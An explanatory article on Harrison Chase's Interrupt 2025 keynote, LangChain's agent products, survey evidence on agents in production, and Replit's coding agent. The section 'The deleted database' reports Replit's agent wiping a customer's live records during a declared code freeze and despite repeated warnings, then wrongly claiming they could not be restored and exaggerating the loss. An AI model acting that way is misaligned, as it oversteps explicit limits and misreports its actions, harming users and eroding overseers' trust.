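# Harrison Chase's keynote at Interrupt 2025 and the conference's case for AI agents in production

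## The conference and Chase's claim that agents had reached production

Interrupt is a yearly conference about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. LangChain, a San Francisco company that makes software for building agents, held the first one at The Midway in that city on 13 and 14 May 2025, with workshops on the first day and talks on the second. Harrison Chase, the company's co-founder and chief executive, limited the event to 750 places when he announced it that February in *Introducing Interrupt* (2025). About 800 people came, according to LangChain's *Recap of Interrupt 2025* (2025).

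Chase (2025) opened the day of talks in *Interrupt 2025 Keynote* by declaring that "Agents are here". He said companies had built many agents in 2024, and that in 2025 those agents were starting to go into production, meaning use by real customers or staff. The speakers who followed came from Cisco, Uber, Replit, LinkedIn, BlackRock, JPMorgan, the legal AI firm Harvey and others, and Chase said he had looked for people who had built agents and put them to work. LangChain had an interest in the claim, since it sells tools for agents and many of the speakers' companies were its customers. Cisco's customer experience group was also the conference's main sponsor.

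### What an agent does

A large language model (LLM) takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces text. On its own, it cannot look up an order or pay anyone. An agent is software in which an LLM chooses some of the steps and calls tools, which are ordinary functions such as a database search. LangChain defines the simplest kind of agent as an LLM calling tools in a loop.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer messages on its help page, and a customer writes that the kettle she ordered arrived cracked. The shop's program sends the model her message, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to run the order lookup. The program runs it, adds the result to the text (one kettle, £30, delivered nine days ago) and calls the model again. The model next outputs a request for the shop's returns policy, and after that a request to refund £30. The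 shop does not let software pay out money unsupervised, so the program waits until a member of staff approves the refund. The model then produces a message to the customer.

Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. A question about opening hours would have led to a different sequence, or to no tool calls. The context is everything the model receives at one step, and it grows as results come in. A trace is the record of the whole run, with every call, input and output.

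### From a side project to a company

Before co-founding LangChain, Chase tested machine learning models at Robust Intelligence, where he worked until the end of 2022, according to Contrary Research. At meetups that autumn he kept meeting people who were building with language models and solving the same problems. Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, recalls putting the common patterns into a Python package of perhaps 800 lines. ChatGPT came out a month later, and interest rose sharply. He and Ankush Gola founded the company in February 2023.

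Chase said in the keynote that his company exists because it is easy to get something working with an LLM but hard to make it reliable enough to matter in a business. In a demonstration, the kettle agent has to work only once, on a message the developer picked. As a product, it has to handle customers who give no order number, who bought two kettles or who are lying, and it may not produce the same output twice for the same message.

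LangChain's own library was an example of the problem. Chase writes that from the summer of 2023 developers complained that updates broke their code, prompts were hidden inside the package, and the shortcuts that made it quick to start with got in the way when they tried to customise it for production. The company responded with LangSmith, a commercial platform for recording and testing what LLM applications do, and LangGraph, a second open-source framework that gives developers more control. Deutscher (2026) explains in *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* that the open-source packages are free and the revenue comes from LangSmith.

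In November 2026 LangChain raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, more than double its valuation a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*). It had 435 full-time staff and said that more than 7,000 organisations used LangSmith.

### The agent engineer

Chase called the person who closes the gap an agent engineer, a role that combines four skills. The first is prompting, since an LLM's output depends on the text it gets. The second is engineering, which covers the tools, the data pipelines that bring in the right information, and deployment. The third is product sense. Agents usually take over work that people already do, so somebody has to understand that work, such as when a shop sends a new kettle instead of a refund. The fourth is machine learning, which here is mostly evaluation. The engineer runs the agent on many cases and scores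 the results, because its answers vary and a single good one proves little.

Chase conceded in the same talk that hardly anybody had all four skills yet. Eight months later, on the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, he added that the teams doing this work often had more junior people, who had fewer fixed ideas about how to build software.

### Many models

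Chase then set out three beliefs about how people were building agents and tied a LangChain product to each. The first was that agents would rely on many different models. Some models cost a lot but can reason for a long time, some are fast and good at one narrow job, and some write well. The shop might use a cheap model to sort incoming messages and an expensive one to handle disputed refunds. Chase tied this belief to the original LangChain library, which the company had by then turned mainly into a set of connectors. A developer writes code for one interface and can swap one company's model for another's without rewriting the rest.

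Later evidence supports what Chase said about models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, and focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Only 22 of those respondents answered the question about the number of models, and 59% of them said their system used more than one. In 2026, more than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* used three or more. Datadog, which monitors software for its clients, counts models per organisation, so its figure includes companies that run three agents with a different single model in each, which is not quite what Chase meant.

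The reasons for using several models are also more mixed than those Chase gave. Half of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combined models, some to save money or to handle speech. Others had tuned their prompts and tests to one model, found that a newer one broke them, and ended up running both without having chosen to.

### The right context

Reliable agents, Chase said next, start with the right context. A prompt looks like one long string of text, but a program assembles it from parts that come from different places. He listed five. In the shop they might look like this:

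| Part of the prompt | In the kettle case | What a fault here can do |
|---|---|---|
| System message (standing instructions) | "Refund goods damaged in transit" | Without it, the model may offer a voucher that the shop does not issue |
| User input | The customer's complaint | If the program cuts off her last line, the model never receives her request for a new kettle instead |
| Tool results | Price and delivery date | A wrong price produces a wrong refund |
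| Retrieved documents | The returns policy | Last year's policy, with a shorter deadline, leads the model to turn down a valid claim |
| Conversation history | An earlier message with her order number | The model asks her for the number again |

The model is the same in every row. To fix the stale policy, a developer has to see and change the exact text that reaches the model, which is difficult when a framework adds hidden prompts. Chase argued for LangGraph on these grounds. It inserts no prompts, and the developer lays out the steps and the branches between them and decides what each call to the model contains. Chase told VentureBeat that week that a developer can also build in a check where an action has to be right. The shop could compare each refund with the price paid before anyone approves it.

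Developers did want that control. It does not follow that they wanted LangGraph. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had written their own agent code with direct calls to the models, and only three used an outside framework. They gave practical reasons: frameworks did not fit their internal systems, the basic loop is simple enough to write oneself, and some companies forbid certain outside libraries. (Frameworks did better in the survey, where 61% used one and 25% named LangChain or LangGraph.)

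A month after the keynote, the idea had a popular name, "context engineering". *The rise of "context engineering"* (Chase, 2025) defines it as building systems that give an LLM the right information and tools, in the right format, so that it can plausibly do the task. Chase argues that an agent fails either because the model is not good enough or because it did not get what it needed, and that the second cause is more common, especially as models improve. Format also matters, because a short, clear error message helps a model more than a large block of raw data.

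In May 2025 Chase thought the developer should control the context at each step, but by early 2026 his view had shifted. He told Sequoia Capital that in June and July 2025 LangChain noticed that several successful agents, including Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, all ran on a simple loop in which a model calls tools until it is done. Their ingenuity was in how they managed what the model saw along the way. The developer cannot plan each prompt in such a loop because the earlier steps may have pulled in anything. As Chase put it, "you don't actually know what the context at step 14 will be."

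So the work moved into the "harness", the ready-made software around the model. When the context fills up, the harness summarises the older messages and saves the full text in a file where the model can look it up. It can also save very long tool results in a file. Small faults in the harness do damage. Chase described agents that hand part of a job to a second agent and get back only its final message. Sometimes that message amounted to "look at my work above", which the main agent could not see. VentureBeat, in *LangChain's CEO argues that better models alone won't get your AI agent ...*, quoted him as saying that the trend was to give the model more control over what it sees, for instance by letting it load instructions for a job only when the job comes up.

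He also made a stronger claim there, that when agents fail, it is because they lack the right context. His own history of the field does not quite support this. AutoGPT, a program that became hugely popular and then faded, had the same basic design as the best agents of 2026, and Chase says it failed because the models were not good enough. The weaker version from June 2025 seems safer. Much of what models read in practice was also still fixed text, since Datadog estimated that system prompts made up 69% of the input in its customers' traces in March 2026.

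### A team and its traces

Because so few people have all four of the agent engineer's skills, Chase called building agents "a team sport", and he presented LangSmith as a tool the whole team could use together. For example, someone who knows how a shop handles returns but does not program can open a trace and notice that the agent promised a refund before reading the policy. A colleague with a machine learning background can turn that case into a test, and another can rewrite the agent's instructions.

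This belief has the least data behind it of the three, but the argument for traces is sound. Code determines what ordinary software does, so a programmer can read it to find out what went wrong. An agent's behaviour also depends on the model, so the programmer has to look at a record of what the agent did. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey from late 2025, 89% of respondents had some way of observing their agents and 62% could inspect individual steps. LangChain sells a tool for this and recruited the respondents, so the figures for companies in general are probably lower.

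### Downloads and traces as evidence

Chase showed two numbers relevant to whether agents had reached production. Developers had downloaded the LangChain package 70 million times in the previous month (he told VentureBeat 72.3 million), more often than OpenAI's Python library. The volume of traces sent to LangSmith had also jumped at the start of 2025.

He used the download figure to argue that developers want a choice of models, and it is weak evidence even for that. A download is one machine fetching a package once, and *The Python download index*, from the tracking site pepy, warns that the counts don't measure people or active users. Automated test systems may fetch a package again on every run, which raises the count, while copies saved on a developer's own machine lower it. According to PyPI Stats, mirrors (servers that keep their own copies of the packages) probably hide some real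 downloads of popular packages and inflate the counts of obscure ones, by amounts that are hard to work out. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such statistics "highly inaccurate" and "not particularly useful".

In October 2025 Chase wrote that LangChain had a community of over a million developers and 80 million downloads a month. If the community was not much above a million, that is close to eighty downloads per developer per month, too many for people to be installing the library by hand. The comparison with OpenAI's package is a little better than the raw count because the same distortions affect both, but the two are not really rivals, since a developer who uses OpenAI's models through LangChain installs both. Neither the count nor the comparison distinguishes a bank's working agent from a student's weekend project.

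Traces are more direct evidence, because a trace means that something ran. But Chase gave no figures for the rise, and it could have several causes. LangSmith may have won new customers, or existing customers may have begun recording more of their activity. Developers also trace agents while building them, as Chase later stressed, so some of the growth may be testing. Chase took the rise to mean that agents were "providing value", but a trace doesn't record whether the run was useful. LangChain's written recap is more careful than the speech. It says that if LangSmith's volume reflects the wider industry, more agents are going into production.

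### What surveys found

Surveys can at least address the question directly. The research firm Gartner (2025) asked IT managers about it in the weeks around the conference. The consultancy McKinsey began a survey in late June. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* gives the survey's dates, and the Montana Standard published its results on agents. McKinsey asked again a year later, and *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers.

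| Survey | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | May–June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders at organisations with 250 or more staff | 75% piloting, deploying or already using some form of agent |
| McKinsey, from the Montana Standard | June–July 2025 | 1,993 people in 105 countries | 23% scaling agents somewhere in the business, 39% experimenting |
| LangChain | Nov–Dec 2025 | 1,340 people, 63% of them in technology | 57% with agents in production |
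| McKinsey, from Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | 1,719 people | 40% of large organisations and 22% of smaller ones scaling agents |

The results look further apart than they are. Gartner's 75% includes pilots, the stage Chase said companies were leaving behind. LangChain asked about production, but in a public survey about agent engineering, to which people who have built an agent are more likely to respond. McKinsey's samples are broader and its bar is higher, since a company can have one agent serving real customers without "scaling" anything. A fair guess is that in mid-2025 about a quarter of companies were using agents seriously and some others had one or two at work. That is enough to justify saying "agents are here" for a minority of firms.

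The case for a turning point in 2025 is weaker. In LangChain's own surveys, which drew on a favourable sample, the share of respondents with agents in production rose from 51% to 57% in a year, so just over half already had them before the keynote. McKinsey's figures show later growth, and only among large organisations. The share scaling agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026 among organisations with revenues above $1 billion, but stayed flat among smaller ones. Even then, use within each company was limited. Tinkoff and colleagues found no business function in which more than 12% of respondents were scaling agents, and the share who credited AI of any kind with some effect on operating profit was 37%, about the same as the year before. Attendees at Interrupt may also have been less certain than Chase. In *Production is the New Prototype*, an account of the second conference, DeVries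 (2026) remembers the previous year's question as "can agents work?"

The agents that did reach production had limited autonomy. Pan and colleagues asked in more detail than anyone else how deployed systems work, though they drew many participants from their own professional networks and do not offer their numbers as estimates of how common agents are. About 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 teams they interviewed, the agent followed a workflow that people had laid out beforehand. About half of the surveyed systems served a company's own employees, where mistakes do less harm, and 74% of respondents relied on people to check the output. The kettle agent, which took a handful of steps and had a member of staff approve the refund, would have been typical. Only 15% of Gartner's respondents were considering, piloting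 or deploying agents that need no human oversight.

Chase did not dispute this. In January 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that agents were still not reliable enough to work unsupervised. He said that in the best uses he knew of, an agent works for a long time and then hands a first draft, such as a code change or a research report, to a person for review.

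## Chase's forecasts and the products announced with them

Towards the end of the keynote, Chase predicted that software for monitoring agents would grow apart from ordinary monitoring software, that people who cannot program would start building agents, and that deployment would become the next obstacle. LangChain launched products for each prediction that day. Most of those products had new names or successors by late 2026, so readers can compare the forecasts with what the company ended up building.

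### Watching agents

Most companies already monitor their software, typically with a tool that tracks how many requests a service receives, how long each one takes and how many fail. The person watching is often a site reliability engineer, whose job is to keep the service running. Suppose the kettle agent refunds £30 for a kettle the customer bought four years ago. The order lookup worked, the payment went through and the reply took five seconds, so an ordinary dashboard shows no problem. To find the mistake, somebody has to read what went into the model and what came out.

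This is roughly why Chase thought observability, the ability to see from a running system's records what it did and why, would be different for agents. The records are large and unstructured, and they often mix text with images or sound. The reader is also different, someone building the agent who may want to change a prompt or who knows when the shop should pay.

Reading traces one at a time doesn't work for thousands of runs, so LangSmith gained metrics that summarise them. For each tool, a developer could now see how often agents ran it, how long it took and how often it failed. LangSmith also began to show trajectories, the paths that agents take through their tools, with the delays and errors on each path. With invented figures, 1,000 runs of the kettle agent might divide up like this:

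| Path | Runs |
|---|---|
| Order lookup, returns policy, refund | 600 |
| Order lookup, refund | 100 |
| Order lookup, returns policy, reply only | 40 |
| Order lookup, reply only | 260 |

The tool counts alone would show 700 refunds and 640 readings of the policy, so the shop could work out that at least 60 refunds were made without the policy being read. The paths show that the true number is 100. Neither measure shows whether any particular refund was correct. The shop needs evaluations to check that, and LangChain released tools for them on the same day.

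The records did grow. LangChain (2025) reported in October that LangSmith's monthly trace volume had risen twelvefold in a year. In May 2026 the company moved LangSmith's main workloads to SmithDB, a database it had written for traces with many nested steps. Talbot (2026) wrote in *Everything we shipped at Interrupt* that the parts of one trace may arrive over several hours, and that the new database made core tasks up to 15 times faster. By November 2026 LangSmith accepted single uploads of up to 200 megabytes.

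The split from ordinary monitoring is less clear. The monitoring company Datadog analyses LLM traces too, and its venture fund invested in LangChain in October 2025. LangSmith has moved towards ordinary monitoring. Its November 2026 release notes describe charts for servers and databases, and alerts through PagerDuty, a service that calls out engineers when something breaks. A company running an agent needs both kinds of information, and both kinds of vendor seem to want to sell them together.

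Chase also expected people to read the traces, but software now does much of the first reading. In October 2025 LangChain released Insights Agent, which sorts traces by patterns of behaviour. LangSmith Engine, which followed in May 2026, groups failures, compares them with the agent's code and proposes a fix for a person to review. Talbot writes that two customers used Engine to resolve issues affecting thousands of traces, but doesn't give the share of proposed fixes that reviewers rejected, which would be a better measure of how well Engine works.

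### Building agents without the full set of skills

Chase's second forecast was that everyone would be an agent builder. Since hardly anyone had all four skills of the agent engineer, he wanted tools that would let people start with the skills they had. He offered a different product to each of three groups.

LangGraph Pre-Builts offered programmers new to AI ready-made versions of common agent designs. The simplest is a single agent that calls tools. In a supervisor architecture, one agent assigns work to specialised agents. For example, a shop's supervisor might send a question about a late parcel to a delivery agent and a complaint about a broken kettle to a refund agent. In a swarm, the specialised agents pass the conversation directly to one another.

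Pre-Builts conflicted with the argument for LangGraph, which was that the developer decides everything. That week, Chase told VentureBeat that rival frameworks such as CrewAI were easier to learn because they left fewer decisions to the user, "so you're trading ease of adoption for power". A ready-made supervisor involves the same trade-off. LangChain resolved the conflict in October 2025 by rewriting the LangChain library around ready-made designs that run on LangGraph, and keeping LangGraph itself for developers who want to control every step.

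LangChain also announced a new version of LangGraph Studio, a visual tool for inspecting and changing an agent, for people on product teams who don't write much code. Version 2 ran without the desktop app that had limited the first version to Macs, and it could fetch traces from production. A product manager could use it to fix the kettle agent from the earlier example, which promised a refund before reading the returns policy. She would pull that trace into a local copy of the agent, find the model call where the promise appeared, and add "Read the policy before you mention a refund" to the instructions. After Studio reloaded the agent, she could run the case again and add it to a set of tests. The live agent would keep its old instructions until somebody deployed the change. LangChain renamed the tool LangSmith Studio that October.

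Open Agent Platform was for people who don't program. A user picked a template, wrote instructions, chose a model and connected tools through a web page. The tools came from a server that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A document retrieval service could search files such as the shop's returns policy and put the relevant passages in the prompt. A registry listed the agents people had made, and a built-in supervisor could coordinate them. LangChain's *Open Agent Platform* promised that all this would be "as easy as drag, drop, and connect".

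Open Agent Platform had a successor, Agent Builder, within six months. Sproul and Crowder (2025), in *Introducing LangSmith's No Code Agent Builder*, called Open Agent Platform an "early iteration of this product". In Agent Builder, the user describes the job and answers follow-up questions. The software then writes the instructions, connects the tools and sets the events that start the agent, such as an incoming email. Open Agent Platform is open source, so a company that adopted it can maintain it, but LangChain's no-code launches in 2026 were for its successor.

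Sproul and Crowder had also concluded that diagrams were the wrong tool for beginners. In a visual workflow builder, the user draws each step and branch as boxes and arrows. They argued that this is harder to learn than it looks, and that a complicated job soon produces an unmanageable diagram. OpenAI's experience with the visual builder it launched in October 2025 fits that view. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced that the builder would close on 30 November 2026. OpenAI directed users who wanted code to its programming kit and the rest to agents that they instruct in ordinary language.

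It is hard to say how many people outside engineering have built agents. When Agent Builder left its private preview, LangChain reported that users had made "thousands of agents" for jobs like sorting email and researching sales prospects. That is a fair start for a preview, but it counts agents created, and many people try such a tool only once. Sproul and Crowder themselves expected technical teams to keep building many of the busiest customer-facing agents. LangChain has also been inconsistent about when people who aren't developers became able to build agents. It announced in May 2025 that they could, but LangChain's *Introducing LangSmith Fleet* (2026), published in March, says that building an agent still required an engineer "just six months ago".

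LangChain renamed Agent Builder to Fleet and added features that seem to address the problems a company has once many amateurs are building agents. An agent's owner can let colleagues run, copy or edit it, and chooses whose access it uses. One type of agent acts with the permissions of whoever is running it, so it can open only the documents that person can already open. The other type has a fixed set of credentials, which is convenient for a shared bot but gives everyone who runs it the same access. By then, LangChain believed that making agents had become easy and managing them was the hard part.

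### Running agents

Chase's last forecast was about deployment. A traditional web application answers each request in a fraction of a second. Chase said agents, by contrast, could take ten minutes, an hour or even 12 hours. He said they also came in bursts, because a company might start hundreds or thousands of background jobs at once. They were "flaky", since a call to a model could fail halfway through a job. Many also had to stop and wait for a person, so they had to keep their state, the record of what they had done so far.

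LangGraph Platform, LangChain's product for running agents, became generally available on the day of the keynote after being in beta since June 2024. When a program requests an agent run, the platform queues the job until a worker (a process that runs agents) is free to take it. As the agent moves from step to step, the platform saves checkpoints, which are copies of the state from which the agent can resume. If a worker crashes partway through, another can continue from the last checkpoint instead of repeating the whole job.

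The refund example shows how a pause works. At ten on Monday morning, the agent looks up the order, reads the policy and requests a refund of £30. The platform saves the customer's message, both tool results and the pending request. The worker then moves on to other jobs, and nothing needs to run overnight. At ten on Tuesday, a member of staff clicks "approve". The platform puts the job back in the queue, a worker loads the checkpoint, and the agent pays the refund and writes to the customer. The run lasts a day but uses perhaps ten seconds of computing time.

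Developers still have to handle some problems that checkpoints don't solve. If a worker issues the refund and crashes before saving the next checkpoint, its replacement may issue it again, so the payment system has to recognise a repeated request. The saved facts can also go out of date. By Tuesday the shop may have sent the customer a new kettle, so the agent has to check the order again.

Two staff members might also both click "approve" on the same request. LangChain was still refining how it handled this in November 2026, when it added a setting that rejects answers to questions that are no longer open and a signal that removes answered questions from other people's screens.

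A company can get through a burst of jobs faster by adding workers, which is called horizontal scaling. Suppose it starts 1,000 jobs of ten minutes each, and each worker handles one at a time. Fifty workers would finish in 200 minutes, and 500 would finish in 20. The total work is 10,000 worker-minutes in both cases, so the larger group need not cost more if the company can shut down the extra workers afterwards. But this assumes that the model provider will accept 500 agents at once. If the provider limits each customer's calls per minute, the extra workers will just wait.

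Developers reached all this through 30 API endpoints, addresses where another program can send a request, for example to start a run, follow its output or approve a step. Customers could let LangChain host everything, choose a hybrid version in which LangChain ran the management software while the agents and their data stayed on the customer's machines, or run everything on their own systems. A bank that cannot send customer records outside would need one of the last two options, which came only with the most expensive plan.

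LangChain's *LangGraph Platform is now Generally Available* (2025) reported that nearly 400 companies had used the platform to deploy agents into production since the beta. Chase told VentureBeat that the number was more than 370 teams. Both figures are better evidence of production use than downloads, because deploying an agent takes deliberate effort, but they don't show how many of those agents were still running or how heavily they were used.

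LangChain renamed the platform LangSmith Deployment in October 2025 and in May 2026 added Managed Deep Agents, a hosted service for agents that plan, write files and delegate to other agents. It also added a checkpoint option for long jobs that stores only what changed at each step, because saving the full state every time takes more and more space as a run grows.

That investment suggests that some customers had the problem, but not that most would face it next. Chase told VentureBeat that nobody deploying a simple application would want LangGraph Platform. Most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed took few steps before a person stepped in. Even an agent that takes few steps may need to wait a day for that person, so saving state is useful for more agents than handling 12-hour runs is.

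### Oversight and risk

Chase wanted to keep people involved because LLMs "might not do what you expect". He treated risk as unreliability and did not discuss security, misuse or wider harm in the keynote. Those problems can arise even when an agent works as intended, for example when a fraudster learns which complaints lead to refunds.

The products went a little further than the speech, since Open Agent Platform came with logins and access controls. LangChain added much more over the next 18 months. Its sandboxes isolate model-written code from the company's other systems. A gateway between agents and model providers caps spending and removes personal data from requests. By November 2026 administrators could also set policies that block a tool or require approval before an agent uses it, and when two policies conflict, the block takes precedence. Chase had presented approval in the keynote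 as a remedy for unpredictable models, and it was now also a security control.

### Running time and task length

Chase predicted that agents would run for longer and longer. The best-known measurements of AI progress are based on how long tasks take people, not how long agents run, so they don't confirm his prediction, although they seem to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

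Two months before the keynote, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 (METR, 2026). In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's update that November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models were still improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research, and that those skills had become harder to measure. Assuming, for illustration, that an agent works four times as fast as a person, a 16-hour task would take it four hours. Chase was already describing 12-hour runs in 2025. The refund agent is the opposite case, because its run lasts a day for a task that takes a shop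 assistant five minutes.

Longer horizons make Chase's forecast more likely, because more long jobs become worth giving to an agent. The trend looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

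For a business, the main difficulty is the 50% success rate. METR warned in January 2026 that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that its tests would need many more tasks to measure horizons at 99%. Results also vary greatly by type of work. In earlier tests, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, as an agent would have to do with an old ordering system that it could not access any other way. Agents also lag on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful.

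Figures from inside AI companies suggest a gap between tests and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the projected horizons from a different index of model ability, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Even so, ratios that large are a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 16-hour test result can be left alone for 16 hours.

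Direct evidence on how long agents run is more limited. LangChain built its trace database and checkpoint storage for runs that last hours, probably because some customers already had such runs. It has not published how long its customers' agents typically run, which would settle whether Chase's forecast was right.

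## What Replit, LinkedIn and Klarna reported

At Interrupt, one of LangChain's customers said how long its agent ran. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, which lets people build software in a web browser, joined Chase on stage after the keynote to talk about the company's coding agent. LinkedIn gave a talk about an agent for recruiters. In its launch post for LangGraph Platform, LangChain listed Klarna, a Swedish payments company, among the companies it worked with, along with Replit and LinkedIn. Nearly all the results come from these companies or from LangChain.

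### Replit: longer runs, fewer interruptions

Replit Agent turns a description into a working app. A shop owner who cannot program might ask for a page where customers register returns, and the agent would write the code and set up the database.

The first version, released in September 2024, involved the user often. "We don't strive for full autonomy," Catasta said at the time. According to LangChain's *Transforming how users build software from scratch, to code, to application*, a manager agent oversaw the job, editor agents wrote the code, and a verifier agent checked it and frequently asked the user questions. Replit divided the work this way because a single agent in charge of all the tools made more mistakes. The software also saved a version of the code at every major step so users could return to an earlier one. Replit had found that the first few steps of a long job usually went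 well but later ones were less reliable.

By May 2025 Catasta was aiming for much more autonomy. In *Building Replit Agent v2*, his conversation with Chase, he said that version 1 had worked alone for a couple of minutes at most, while version 2, which became generally available in late March, often ran for 10 to 15. He credited a redesign and better models, particularly Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Replit's staff first tried the agent on their own work and gradually let it run for longer. Volunteers then tested it and liked it so much that the company hurried to release it. Catasta said the agent used the extra time for useful work, but he gave no success rate for the longer runs.

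He described a constant tension over when to involve the user. A person can catch an agent that is going wrong, but users don't want the agent to interrupt them when it is doing well. He said users got used to each gain in autonomy within about a week and then wanted more.

Suppose the agent building the returns page hasn't been told whether customers must upload a photo of the damage. If it asks, the work stops until the shop owner notices the question, but if it guesses, it may work for ten minutes on the wrong thing. Replit compromised by letting users stop or redirect the agent by chat while it worked, and by notifying them on their phones when it needed an answer.

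Catasta wanted the next version to send fewer notifications. Replit relied entirely on users to test their apps, and much of that testing was trivial, such as typing data into a form and clicking around. He expected that an agent that could operate a browser would soon take over this work.

A browser test can show that the returns form saves an entry, but not that the owner wanted a photo with each claim, so testing would remove only some of the agent's reasons to ask the user. Chase raised this problem, and Catasta agreed that few people write a full specification. Some typed two lines into a chatbot, got a long specification back and expected the agent to follow every item, which it could not yet do. Catasta hoped the agent would do about 90% of the job alone, then ask the user to help finish it.

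### Speed, models and users at Replit

Longer runs also mean longer waits. Catasta ranked performance and cost as almost equally important, and latency, the time a user waits, as a distant third. Version 2 increased the wait almost tenfold, which he called possibly the scariest bet of the launch, and some users were shocked for the first week or so. The bet made sense because Replit was aiming at people who cannot program, and they may not know what to ask for next if a fast agent gives them a broken app. A shopper waiting in a chat window would probably rank speed higher.

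Replit used several models in a single run, as Chase's first belief would suggest. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the main work and smaller, faster models for minor jobs. Users could not choose the models. Replit had tuned its prompts closely to its models, and Catasta said that offering a choice could mean maintaining three sets of prompts instead of one. A common interface like LangChain's makes it easy to switch models in the code, but developers still have to rewrite the prompts.

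Replit later changed its policy. In *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026), it introduced software that picks a model for each task, though subscribers on two paid plans can still pick their own. The company reported the same quality as its previous "Max Mode" at 65% lower cost, but did not describe the tests behind that figure.

Catasta also said that users were on track to create about one million applications a month. Replit had opened a free tier in February, and he said that many of these users were just finding out what an agent could do. The number is therefore a sign of wide interest, but it doesn't measure how many of the apps were used after they were made. He gave better, though anecdotal, evidence of serious use when he said that some people had spent hundreds of hours on one project without writing any code, often to build an internal tool for their company.

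The share of users who edited code by hand had fallen from one in four to one in ten, and Catasta's goal was zero. The drop may not be due only to a better agent, because Replit had also hidden the editor, and the free tier may have changed who the users were. For example, if 25 of 100 users edit code and 150 people who can't program join, the share falls to 25 in 250, or one in ten, even if the agent and everyone's habits stay the same.

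Catasta's target for version 3 was an hour of autonomy, "hopefully in a few months". Agent 3 arrived that September, and Replit (2025) said it could run for up to 200 minutes. As he had planned, the agent could also test apps in a real browser and fix the faults it found. Its maximum running time beat his target, but the 10 to 15 minutes he had quoted for version 2 described common runs, so it is unclear whether Agent 3 reached an hour in ordinary use.

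Soon afterwards, Replit let users choose how independently the agent worked. Its *September 19, 2025* (2025) release notes list four levels. At the lowest, the agent only carries out a list of tasks. The second level adds a review of the code, the third adds a review of the whole app, and at the highest the agent also does its own planning. These options fit Catasta's observation that some users like to hand over the work and others prefer to stay involved.

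### The deleted database

Two months after the conference, Replit's agent deleted a customer's live data. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent nine days building an app with it. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that nothing should be changed, and by SaaStr's count he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore them, but he did.

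Fortune (2025) quoted the agent's explanation that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards in the same way as any other text. The agent's account was also unreliable in other respects. For example, it wrote to Lemkin that it had destroyed "months of work", although the project was nine days old.

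A better explanation, based on SaaStr's account of the system, is that the app used a single database for both development and live use, so the agent could reach real records while it was experimenting. The instructions in capital letters could make a deletion less likely, but the agent was still able to delete those records.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within days. Replit would give each app separate development and production databases, make it easier to restore earlier versions, and let the agent read Replit's documentation so it could tell users what they could recover. It would also add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases was the most important change, because it protects live data even when the model fails to follow its instructions. SaaStr welcomed the changes but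 doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

Replit's documentation now describes this separation. For most apps, the agent can look at production data only through a read-only copy. The kettle shop could do the same with its order records, since an agent that looks up orders doesn't need to delete them.

### Replit in 2026

Replit later combined longer runs with new points for review. In Agent 4, users can approve each task before it reaches the main app, according to GamesBeat's *Replit introduces Agent 4 to treat software development as creative work*. Several agents can also work at once. In May 2025, Catasta had said running agents in parallel was easy enough, but merging their changes was hard even for the best models. The new design, which Ho, Kaylani and colleagues demonstrated a year later, splits a job into tasks based on which ones depend on others, gives each task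 its own copy of the project, and merges the results bit by bit.

In November, Replit launched Missions, a service in which many agents pursue a goal within a budget (Replit, 2026). In the company's example, agents spent two days and up to $3,000 building a system to monitor its applications. Replit wrote that the agents tested the system against performance and reliability goals, but did not give the results or compare the system with a commercial product.

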